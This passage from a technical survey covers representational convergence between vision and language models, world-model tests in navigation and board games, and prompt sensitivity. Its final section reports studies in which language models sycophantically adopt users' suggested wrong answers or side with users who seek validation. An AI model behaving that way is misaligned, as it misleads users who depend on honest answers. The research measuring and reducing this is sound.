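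The disagreements between images and recordings are harder to classify. It can be harder to tell what made a sound, or where it came from, with a recording than with a photograph. Cho and Park also acknowledge that the questions with differing answers may be more difficult or ambiguous. Some of the 23–70% disagreement may therefore occur because the evidence is clearer in one modality than in the other.

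## Whether scale brings separately trained networks to one representation

Huh and colleagues' platonic representation hypothesis holds that networks that differ in training objective, data and modality are converging on one statistical model of reality, which their representations encode. This model would capture how likely events are to occur, alone and together. Huh and colleagues expect larger models, more data and more varied tasks to drive the convergence. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, with training data likened to the shadows through which the prisoners know the world.

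Their mathematical argument predicts very close agreement. As described earlier, an ideal contrastive learner's inner products equal the pointwise mutual information of the items, up to a constant. If every event has one photograph and one caption, two photographs occur together as often as their captions do. An image network and a text network would then learn the same inner products apart from the constant, and they would agree on every distance because the constant cancels. Real captions do not match photographs one-to-one, and the experiments tested a weaker kind of agreement.

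### Two measurements

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with different architectures, training objectives and datasets. They grouped the models by their average performance on VTAB, a collection of varied image tasks, and computed mutual nearest-neighbour scores within each group. Representations were more alike among the more competent models than among the weaker ones.

They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair of models, they scored every combination of layers using $k = 10$ neighbours and kept the highest score. Agreement with the vision models rose roughly linearly with a language model's ability to predict text. The training objective matters as well as scale. CLIP's image encoders, which had learned from captions, scored higher than other vision models, but fine-tuning them to classify images lowered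 their scores.

The scores reached only 0.16, meaning that a photograph and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a major difference between the models. More detailed captions raised the scores in a separate test, so part of the gap probably comes from what captions omit.

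### Calibration against shuffled pairs

Gröger and colleagues start their objection from two effects described earlier. Even for unrelated representations, CKA rises with the width of the vectors, and the best score over all layer pairs rises with depth. CKA rises with width because unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular when they have many more dimensions than there are items. Each item then resembles only itself in both networks, and this shared pattern raises CKA. Depth affects the mutual nearest-neighbour score, but width does not.

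To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layer pair. Repeating this many times shows which scores arise by chance. If $\tau$ is the threshold that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated version of a score $s$ is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

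Suppose a small language model has a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, while a large one has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40. Their calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.17, so the large model scores lower after calibration even though its raw score is higher.

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the original 1,024 items. Before calibration, CKA scores correlated at 0.86 with the language models' capability ranking. Calibration reduced this to 0.45, while the correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after calibration. More capable language models therefore seemed to match vision models more closely in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart they are.

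Gröger and colleagues call their alternative the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge to shared local neighbourhood relationships. This claim is weaker than the platonic one, because networks that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours. They therefore present their hypothesis as a refinement of the platonic one, not a refutation.

### Larger collections

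With only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it: a photograph of a car may have other vehicles as neighbours because the collection contains nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 queries but searched for their neighbours in collections of up to 15 million items. They mainly compared DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, with a 3-billion-weight version of the language model OpenLLaMA.

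For $k = 10$, the score for images and text fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. For $k = 1$, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of models that received the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections, so adding items does not necessarily eliminate agreement. The score for images and text was also stable when $k$ was kept at 1% of the collection's size.

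Koepke and colleagues give an example of how the two models' matches can differ in a large collection. The vision model may match a photograph of a car to one of another car in the same pose, while the language model matches the photograph's caption to one that names the same make of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they are different items. In the original set-up, ten neighbours made up about 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the "local" agreement in Gröger and colleagues' results is agreement about broad categories.

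The link between capability and agreement also depended on the size of the neighbourhood. With a million items, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 at $k = 10$, but they did when $k$ was 1% of the collection.

Koepke and colleagues then tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 items, including models released after the 2024 study. They fitted a line to the older models' scores and used it to predict the newer models' scores. When they measured capability by tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, the line predicted the newer scores less accurately than the average of those scores did. When they used two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the line explained 30% and 49% of the variation. The levelling-off therefore depends partly on how researchers measure capability. The comparison also used only DINOv2 vision models, which could limit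 the agreement.

Better captions did not close the gap between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. They compared models with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which here is the rank correlation between two models' distances for all pairs of items. Agreement between image and text models stopped improving at captions of 100 to 250 words, where it was 51–58% of the level between two vision models. By CKA, which is most sensitive to the main directions of variation, it was 83–92% of that level.

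Keeping only the three strongest directions in each representation gave an RSA of 0.75, compared with 0.55 for the full representations. This supports the view that images and text share a coarse layout but organise the details differently. However, another comparison from the same experiment did not clearly show that details within categories were less shared than the arrangement of the categories. Agreement within single categories was 77–85% of the vision models' level. Agreement between category averages was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models.

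### Relations and distances

Two papers from autumn 2026 reinterpret these results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neighbour scores and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour scores are local and depend only on which items are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could explain why the trend disappears under CKA.

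To separate them, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all items with the smallest total length. A tree over $n$ items has $n - 1$ links, and the score is the share of these links that two networks' trees have in common.

The five sentences from the earlier table show how this works. These are the links in each language:

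| English tree | French tree |
|---|---|
| dog asleep – cat asleep | dog asleep – dog barking |
| cat asleep – dog barking | dog barking – cat asleep |
| dog barking – train late | cat asleep – bus late |
| train late – bus late | bus late – train late |

The trees share two of their four links, sleeping cat to barking dog and train to bus, so the score is 0.5.

Across the 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibrated tree overlap generally grew with model size, as the neighbour score did. You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two networks. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to about 0.39, the neighbour score kept 39.2% of its original value and the tree score kept 34.9%. At a setting ten times as strict, they kept 5.8% and 5.5%. This weighting was bound to lower both scores, but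 it also flattened their growth with model size. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

### The lattice of criteria

Yao and colleagues argue that no one can judge whether the platonic hypothesis is true without specifying which changes leave a representation the same. If any invertible linear map is allowed, two networks whose vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are items will almost always count as equivalent on those items. If the distances between vectors have to match exactly, hardly any pair of different networks will count as equivalent.

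Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange the possible criteria by strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of networks that meets the first also meets the second. Agreement on all distances implies agreement on their order, which implies agreement on each item's neighbours and on the spanning tree, though neither of these two implies the other. The criteria form a lattice, a branching order in which any two criteria have a weakest criterion that implies both and a strongest one that both imply. Huh and colleagues' idealised argument concerns the top of this lattice, while their neighbour scores test a criterion near the bottom.

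Shi and colleagues use this framework to re-examine the earlier findings. They show that a spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the example above, both shared links join nearest neighbours, and the trees differ in the link between animals and vehicles. In real vision and language models, about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. Other links matched more often than chance in most pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size. Tree overlap is therefore weak evidence for global convergence.

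Shi and colleagues' account of the larger collections differs less from Koepke and colleagues' than it first appears. Adding items brings an item's tenth-nearest neighbour closer, so a score with fixed $k$ tests finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop in the score to this change of scale. Koepke and colleagues also say that the test becomes finer, and both groups find that images and text agree much less on these finer distinctions.

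The more serious disagreement is about calibration. CKA's chance level differs between layers because it rises with the number of directions in which a layer's vectors vary substantially. When researchers calibrate the maximum over all layer pairs, the layers with the highest chance level largely set the threshold, even if the highest real score comes from other layers. Suppose the large model's score of 0.50 comes from a layer pair that scores 0.10 after shuffling, while another pair scores 0.40 after shuffling. Calibrating the first pair alone lowers the score to 0.44, but calibrating the maximum lowers it to 0.17.

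Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models. The table shows the average rank correlation between model size and the maximum CKA score with vision models.

| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7–30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
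| Pythia | 0.07–6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. When the researchers instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

This does not establish global convergence either. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. For LLaMA-1, calibrating every layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The results also depended on how the researchers prepared the vectors. The original method limits extreme values before scaling vectors to length 1. With this method, model size in the BLOOMZ family had a correlation of 0.70 with middle-layer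 CKA and 0.84 with the neighbour score. Without the limit, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92.

The remaining differences between images and text also seem to be more than a difference in how distances are scaled. If both models ranked all distances in the same order, some increasing curve would convert one set of distances into the other. After fitting a straight line, Shi and colleagues found that the best such curve explained at most about another 0.1% of the discrepancy.

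### From two networks to one

None of these comparisons directly measures whether a network represents equivalent inputs alike, because each network receives only one form of each situation. Two networks can place the same inputs near each other while both separate every sentence from its translation, and a network that represents translations alike can still arrange inputs differently from every other network.

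Agreement can also reflect a shared mistake. If two networks both place "The dog is asleep on the sofa" next to "The dog is not asleep on the sofa", their neighbour score rises even though both may be over-merging.

A vision model that represents equivalent images more alike can score lower on the standard measure of agreement with a language model. Koepke and colleagues tested collections with several generated images for each caption. If the vision model represents these images alike, an image's nearest neighbour will often be another image of the same caption. The language model has only one copy of that caption, so the caption's nearest neighbour must be a different caption. The standard measure counts this as disagreement. Scores fell as the researchers added images, and they attribute the drop partly to the measure itself.

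Similarity between networks still matters for what a combined network could learn. Huh and colleagues cite Merullo and colleagues, who connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map and got good results on captioning images and answering questions about them. If the two models already arrange situations similarly, a simple map can bring an image close to the text that describes it. The combined system still has to learn that map, and the map may not work equally well for all content. If the models share only broad categories, the map could place the photograph of the sleeping dog near sentences about dogs but not closest to its own caption.

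Researchers could test merging directly by giving a multilingual model a set of sentences, each in both English and French, and checking whether each sentence's nearest neighbour is its translation. They could then check whether this happens more often in larger models. Adding sentences that differ only slightly in wording but describe different situations would show whether the model also represents those situations differently.

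### Scale as a cause

Most of the evidence that scale makes networks more alike comes from comparing existing models, which differ in more than one way. Width and depth grow together within the language-model families, and models from different developers were often trained on overlapping internet text. Huh and colleagues add that researchers tend to favour systems that resemble human reasoning, which could make models more alike for reasons unrelated to scale.

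Shi and colleagues ran a controlled test with linear autoencoders, small networks that learn to reproduce their input from an intermediate representation. Such a network can stretch the representation in one layer and undo the stretch in the next, so its output does not determine the distances between inputs in that representation. With ordinary gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs met the researchers' criteria for agreement on neighbours or distances at any finite amount of data. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably once each run had at least 4,096 examples.

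By contrast, all 96 pairs of deeper image networks trained on 250,000 images without weight decay agreed on neighbours in the representation tested, although the researchers had predicted that they would not do so reliably. The autoencoder therefore shows that scale can fail to produce agreement, but not how often this happens in practice.

Agreement also varies between inputs. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, rotated the representations of four vision models into a common space and measured how far apart the models placed each image. For images on which the vision models agreed most, local similarity between vision and language models was up to twice as high as for other images. The researchers did not identify what these images have in common. An average similarity score can therefore rise because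 models agree more on a few images, with little change on the rest.

The evidence that scale makes representations converge is strongest for broad categories. More capable models represent these more similarly, both in the original experiment and in the million-item collection when neighbourhoods are enlarged proportionally, although the trend seems to level off for newer language models on reasoning tests. Whether scale also aligns finer structure is disputed. Vision models share much of this structure with one another, as do language models, but the similarity between image and text representations is low and has no clear trend with capability. Koepke and colleagues mainly varied the language models and left scaling both kinds of model together to future work, so larger vision models might still change this result.

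## Different histories that lead to the same state

In board games, street maps and other systems with fixed rules, an input is a history, such as a list of moves, and the rules determine the state it leads to. Researchers can therefore calculate exactly which inputs are equivalent, rather than having to judge it as a translator must for two sentences.

### Equivalence by continuation

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the theory of formal languages, identifies states by what can happen next. Two histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ lead to the same state if the same continuations are legal after both. That is, for every continuation $x$,

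$$s_1x \text{ is legal} \iff s_2x \text{ is legal}.$$

Two histories belong to the same class if the same continuations are legal after both. If there are finitely many classes, a machine with one state per class can check whether any sequence is legal, and no smaller machine can. Predictive equivalence is stricter, since it also requires each continuation to have the same probability after both histories.

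Suppose a walker starts on square 1 of a four-square corridor and can step left (L) or right (R) but cannot leave the corridor. The histories R and RRL both end on square 2, so they are equivalent. The history RR ends on square 3. The walker can step either way from both squares, so the legal next moves do not distinguish the two states. The continuation RR distinguishes them because it is legal from square 2 but would leave the corridor from square 3.

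A network can predict legal next moves without tracking the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 that has 1,000 rows, where players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

### The compression and distinction tests

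Vafa and colleagues turned the theorem into two tests. In both, a model accepts a continuation if it gives each of the continuation's tokens a probability above a threshold, normally 0.01.

The compression test uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. For each pair, the researchers sample 30 continuations that the model accepts after the first history and check whether it also accepts them after the second. The pair scores 1 if the model accepts all 30 and 0 otherwise. The average score over many pairs is the compression precision, and a low value indicates under-merging.

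The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states. The researchers collect continuations that are legal after the first history but not the second, leaving out any whose opening moves already separate the two. Distinction recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts only after the first history. Distinction precision takes the continuations that the model accepts only after the first history and measures the share that are in fact legal only then. Low values indicate over-merging.

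In the corridor, a model that accepts every move passes the compression test on R and RRL. But it accepts the continuation RR after both R and RR, so it fails to distinguish squares 2 and 3. A model that counts only steps to the right makes the opposite error. It accepts RR after R but rejects it after RRL, although both histories end on square 2.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route lists an origin and a destination, then compass directions. The state is the current intersection and the destination. One training set contained shortest routes, another routes that were shortest after adding random traffic delays, and the third random walks.

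| Training routes | Intersection read by a probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with random traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, so neither this test nor the probe revealed the problem.

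The researchers also reconstructed a map from each model's routes, adding a false street only when a route could not continue on the real ones. The random-walk model's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or needed flyovers above other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just random.

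Replacing 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with random legal ones cut its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced, and 74% of the time when three-quarters were replaced.

A compression precision of 0.50 sounds worse than it may be, because one failure among 30 continuations is enough to fail a pair. If continuations failed independently, a failure rate of 2.3% would produce this score. The threshold matters too. A turn with a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after the other fails the pair at the usual threshold. Vafa and colleagues repeated the tests on the random-walk model with other thresholds, using fewer samples:

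| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

They conclude that the model is incoherent at every threshold. But at a threshold of 0.0001 it does fairly well on both tests, so its poor compression at 0.01 depends heavily on how they treat unlikely turns. The other two models' distinction recall never exceeded 0.34.

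Their low recall may have another cause. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give most legal detours almost no probability, which would lower its score on the distinction test. With random traffic, the route so far can also reveal which streets are slow, so two histories that reach the same intersection may not be predictively equivalent. Random walks avoid both problems because they include every legal turn, and because the earlier route gives no further information about the rest once the current intersection, the destination and the number of steps taken are known.

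### Othello and seating puzzles

Training data made an even larger difference in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing transformers, one trained on synthetic games and one on championship games. The synthetic model scored 0.98 for compression precision, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The championship model scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the models' own, the synthetic model completed 97% of games legally and the championship model completed 5%.

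Training on varied data therefore seems to help a network treat different histories alike when they lead to the same state, perhaps because the data contains more histories for each state and more continuations after them. But championship players avoid most legal moves, so a model trained on their games may score worse on the tests because it predicts expert play correctly. The same may be true of a model trained on shortest routes.

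The same paper tested eight language models on seating puzzles with three people and three seats. Here the history is a list of statements, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", and the state is the set of arrangements that fit all of them. The researchers asked each model whether further statements were possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression precision was only 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. According to the paper's text, every model's compression precision was 40% or lower, but its table gives 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights. These models are now outdated, and their scores are a poor guide to current models.

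### Inside the random-walk model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk taxi model internally and found an accurate map. They computed a direction in the model's vectors for each intersection. In one middle layer, these directions identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new routes. The model also uses this information. When they changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, the model output the turn that would reach the destination from there. This worked in at least one ride for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

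They then inspected 146 pairs of histories from the compression test. Both histories decoded to the correct shared intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. In another experiment, they kept the histories fixed and moved the destination further away. Compression precision fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although both histories still decoded correctly in 99.8% of cases. The failures therefore arose later in the ride, after the model had correctly encoded the intersection where the two histories meet.

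Beckmann and colleagues trace these later failures to interference. The model stores 4,516 intersections as directions in vectors of 1,600 numbers, so the directions overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, noise can make the direction for another intersection stronger, and the model then favours turns that are legal there. The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of the researchers' test rides. Strengthening the signal or removing the noise made illegal turns much less likely.

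The model normally uses its map but sometimes loses track of its position, which is a more specific problem than having information without using it. It estimates its position partly from the vectors at several earlier steps, and these differ between two histories even if they end at the same intersection. So even when a transformer represents two histories alike at one step, other differences between them can still affect later predictions. This explanation comes from the random-walk model, and the shortest-route models may fail for other reasons.

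The stored intersections also group by their legal turns. For 91% of them, the direction is closest to the average direction for intersections with the same legal turns. This limits the effect of mistaking one intersection for another, since a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is then often legal at the right one.

### The inductive bias probe

The fine-tuning experiment described at the start provides a different kind of test. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues call it an inductive bias probe, because it measures how a network generalises from little data. Let $m_D$ be the network after fine-tuning on a small dataset $D$ whose labels depend only on the state. The two measures are

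$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big),$$

for respecting and distinguishing state. The probabilities are averages over 100 datasets of 100 examples each, which the researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1.

Training a transformer to predict the next move in Othello barely changed its score for respecting the board, which was 0.703 compared with 0.708 for random weights. Its score for distinguishing boards fell from 0.843 to 0.624. But when the researchers then trained it to judge which colour has more pieces, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that started from random weights. Next-move training had therefore taught it something useful about the board that the 100-example test did not detect.

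Vafa and colleagues suggest that networks group Othello boards by their legal next moves. The transformer scored 0.458 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 at distinguishing boards with different ones, and the other four architectures showed the same pattern. This is good evidence for the grouping, but the grouping explains little of the networks' overall weakness on Othello. The score for all pairs was 0.624, almost the same as for pairs with different legal moves, so pairs with the same legal moves must have been rare.

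A transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted planets' positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. The state of each system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. But after fine-tuning on simple functions of the state, the network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones, so it seemed to merge states too much in some cases and too little in others.

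They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of gravity and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$. The search gave a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples, one of them $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same search recovered Newton's law from a simple predictor given the true state, so the search method did not cause the wrong formulas.

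A follow-up in the same paper tested three advanced reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the other times. The prompt did not mention forces. Most predictions were poor, even though the force within each solar system depends only on distance. The experiment measured only the models' answers, on five solar systems, so it is weak evidence about how these models represent states and even weaker evidence about their successors.

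### Belief states

A network that grouped histories only by which tokens can come next would lose distinctions that matter for predicting later tokens. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers keep these distinctions.

Their training data came from sources with a few hidden states. An observer who knows how a source works, but not which state it is in, can assign a probability to each state. This list of probabilities, $\eta$, is the observer's belief state. After token $x$, it changes to

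$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of producing $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Histories that produce the same belief state have the same probabilities for all continuations.

One source repeatedly produces two random bits followed by a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Suppose an observer knows where a group begins and has seen its first bit. The next-token probabilities are the same whether that bit was 0 or 1, since the second bit is equally likely to be either. But the two histories have different futures, because when the second bit is 1, the third is 1 only if the first was 0.

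This source has 36 belief states. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's vectors to these states and measured the distances between the resulting points. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in the measured distances ($R^2 = 0.95$), while differences in next-token probabilities explained only 31%. The transformer therefore kept distinctions that it did not need for predicting the next token.

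Shai and colleagues found the full arrangement only when they combined the vectors from all layers. No single layer represented it well, including the last. They explain that, before its output step, the network can drop distinctions that don't affect the next-token probabilities.

This could reconcile their result with the grouping by legal moves. Fine-tuning with few examples may rely mainly on distinctions prominent in the final layer, even if lower layers contain the full state. Neither study tested this directly. The sources had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, so a transformer may not track belief states as completely in Othello or natural language.

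Networks appear to track at least part of the state in larger environments. In *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*, Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to navigate a grid, usually showing it only the starting layout, an instruction and the moves so far. A small nonlinear probe read the agent's current location from the network's activations with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 10.2% for an untrained network. The same probe therefore worked for many different routes to the same location, although this does not show that the routes produced vectors that were close together.

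### Training for compact states

Transformers can look up any earlier token, which makes a running summary of the history less necessary. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A network could update one bit after each token, but a transformer can instead process pairs of tokens in its first layer, groups of four in the second and so on, recomputing the answer at each position.

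*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a training objective, NextLat, that encourages the transformer to keep a running summary of the tokens so far. A small network receives the transformer's final vector $h_t$ and the next token $x_{t+1}$, and is trained to predict the transformer's next vector, $h_{t+1}$. The small network has no access to earlier tokens, so $h_t$ has to contain the information needed for the prediction, in a form the network can use.

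The NextLat paper proves that if both this prediction and next-token prediction are perfect, $h_t$ is sufficient for predicting all future tokens. Sufficiency does not guarantee that equivalent histories merge. In exact arithmetic, the map from histories to final vectors is injective, so the final vector already determines the whole history and is therefore sufficient. If NextLat makes the representations of equivalent histories more alike, the cause must be something other than sufficiency, such as the small network's limited ability to handle many different versions of one state.

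Teoh and colleagues tested the method on the random-walk taxi data. They compared it with ordinary training and with multi-token prediction, which trains the network to predict several future tokens at once. Effective rank estimates how many dimensions the final vectors substantially use.

| Training method | Compression score | Effective rank | Valid routes with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
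| Next-token prediction | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85% |
| Multi-token prediction | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95% |
| NextLat | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95% |

NextLat had the best compression score, but its advantage over ordinary training was modest. Teoh and colleagues trained all the models for six passes through the data, whereas the original random-walk model was trained for one and scored 0.50. If the two set-ups are otherwise comparable, longer training improved compression more than the new objective did. Multi-token prediction greatly reduced the rank without improving compression, so a model can use fewer dimensions without merging more equivalent histories.

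Multi-token prediction can also merge too much. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) show this in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, using two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. A small linear model that predicts only the next step learns the move from A to C. When it also has to predict two steps ahead, it strengthens the move from A to D, which never occurs in the data. Both C and D lead to E, so either works as an intermediate step for predicting E.

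Their remedy, LSE-MTP, adds two penalties. One keeps each predicted future vector close to the vector the network computes at that later step, and the other keeps it close to the vector for the correct token. On graphs with 100 nodes, they measured the cosine similarity between histories with the same goal and the same next position. For comparison, they also measured it between histories with different goals and between histories with different next positions. The table gives the higher of these two comparison values, for models that predict up to four steps ahead.

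| Graph and training method | Same goal and next position | One of them different | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, next-token | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Random graph, multi-token | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Random graph, LSE-MTP | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Street graph, next-token | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Street graph, multi-token | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Street graph, LSE-MTP | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

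Zhong and colleagues interpret the higher similarities in the first column as better compression. The results on street graphs support this interpretation, because the gap between matching and non-matching histories also widened. On random graphs the gap narrowed, because the new objectives increased the similarity of non-matching histories more than that of matching ones.

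## Wording, order and format, and training models to ignore them

In a board game, the rules determine which histories are equivalent, but someone has to judge which prompts are. A user can reword a question, list its answer options in a different order, or mention which answer they favour. Rewording should not affect the answer to most questions. Whether a stated preference should affect it is less clear, because the user might know something relevant.

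### How much answers change

Sclar and colleagues studied how prompt format affects language models in 2023. According to *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026), this and related work found that outputs can vary substantially with wording and layout even when the meaning stays the same.

Huang and colleagues examined how a user's manner affects sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They gave nine open-weight models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-14B, eight versions of each situation. One version was neutral, and another told the model to judge independently. Others added a line in which the user sounded confident, hedged, expressed distress, asked for validation or claimed that other people agreed.

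Each response was either sycophantic or not, and the sensitivity score is the share of pairs of versions with different labels. If $m$ of the eight responses are sycophantic, the score is

$$\frac{m(8-m)}{28}.$$

The score is 0 if all eight versions agree, 0.25 if one differs, and at most 0.57, so a model that consistently flatters the user also scores low. On open-ended requests for advice, for example, some models sided with the user in most versions. Across the tests, requests for validation and expressions of distress often increased sycophancy, while the instruction to judge independently tended to reduce it. The score counts this reduction as instability too, even though the model is doing what the user asked.

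Multiple-choice questions give a simpler measure. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options. Gemma 2 2B chose the suggested answer 51% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model from 2025, chose it 14% of the time with its reasoning turned off. The models would have chosen some of these answers anyway, since they got 39% and 10% of the questions wrong without suggestions. If those errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the suggestions raised the rates by about 38 and 11 percentage points.

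Some apparent instability comes from the scoring. Researchers often take the most probable letter at the first output token as the model's answer. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found that for up to a fifth of prompts, this letter differed from the answer the model then wrote. A new layout could therefore change the score without changing the written answer. Automated judges also add noise. If a judge mislabels 10% of responses at random, two responses that take the same position get different labels 18% of the time.

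Scoring can also hide instability. One of the models that Gupta and colleagues trained answered D to 54% of questions. If a model always answers D, reordering the options changes which option it chooses but not the letter. Comparing the chosen options would reveal that its answer depends entirely on their order, but comparing only the letters would make it look perfectly consistent.

### Directions for wording and for meaning

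A paraphrase changes a network's vectors, but its effect on later layers depends on the direction of the change. In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) try to separate directions that respond to meaning from directions that respond to wording. They built 1,400 groups of sentences, each around a starting sentence such as "What is the official language of France?" Each group contains 20 paraphrases, such as "Which language holds official status in France?", and 20 sentences with other meanings. Of the sentences with other meanings, ten keep the topic ("What is the national currency of France?") and ten change it.

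At each layer, the researchers subtract the last-token vector of the starting sentence from that of each variant. Let $S_w$ be the average of $\Delta\Delta^\top$ over the differences $\Delta$ that come from rewording, and $S_m$ the same average for changes of meaning. For any direction $v$, the ratio

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{v^\top S_m v}{v^\top (S_w + \epsilon I)\, v}$$

measures how far changes of meaning move the vectors along $v$, relative to changes of wording. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator above zero. The directions with the highest ratios form what the researchers call the invariant subspace.

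Suppose that changes of meaning have an average squared size of 10 along one axis and 8 along another, while paraphrases have 10 and 1. The first axis responds most to meaning, but it responds just as much to wording. The ratio of meaning changes to paraphrase changes is therefore 1 on the first axis and 8 on the second.

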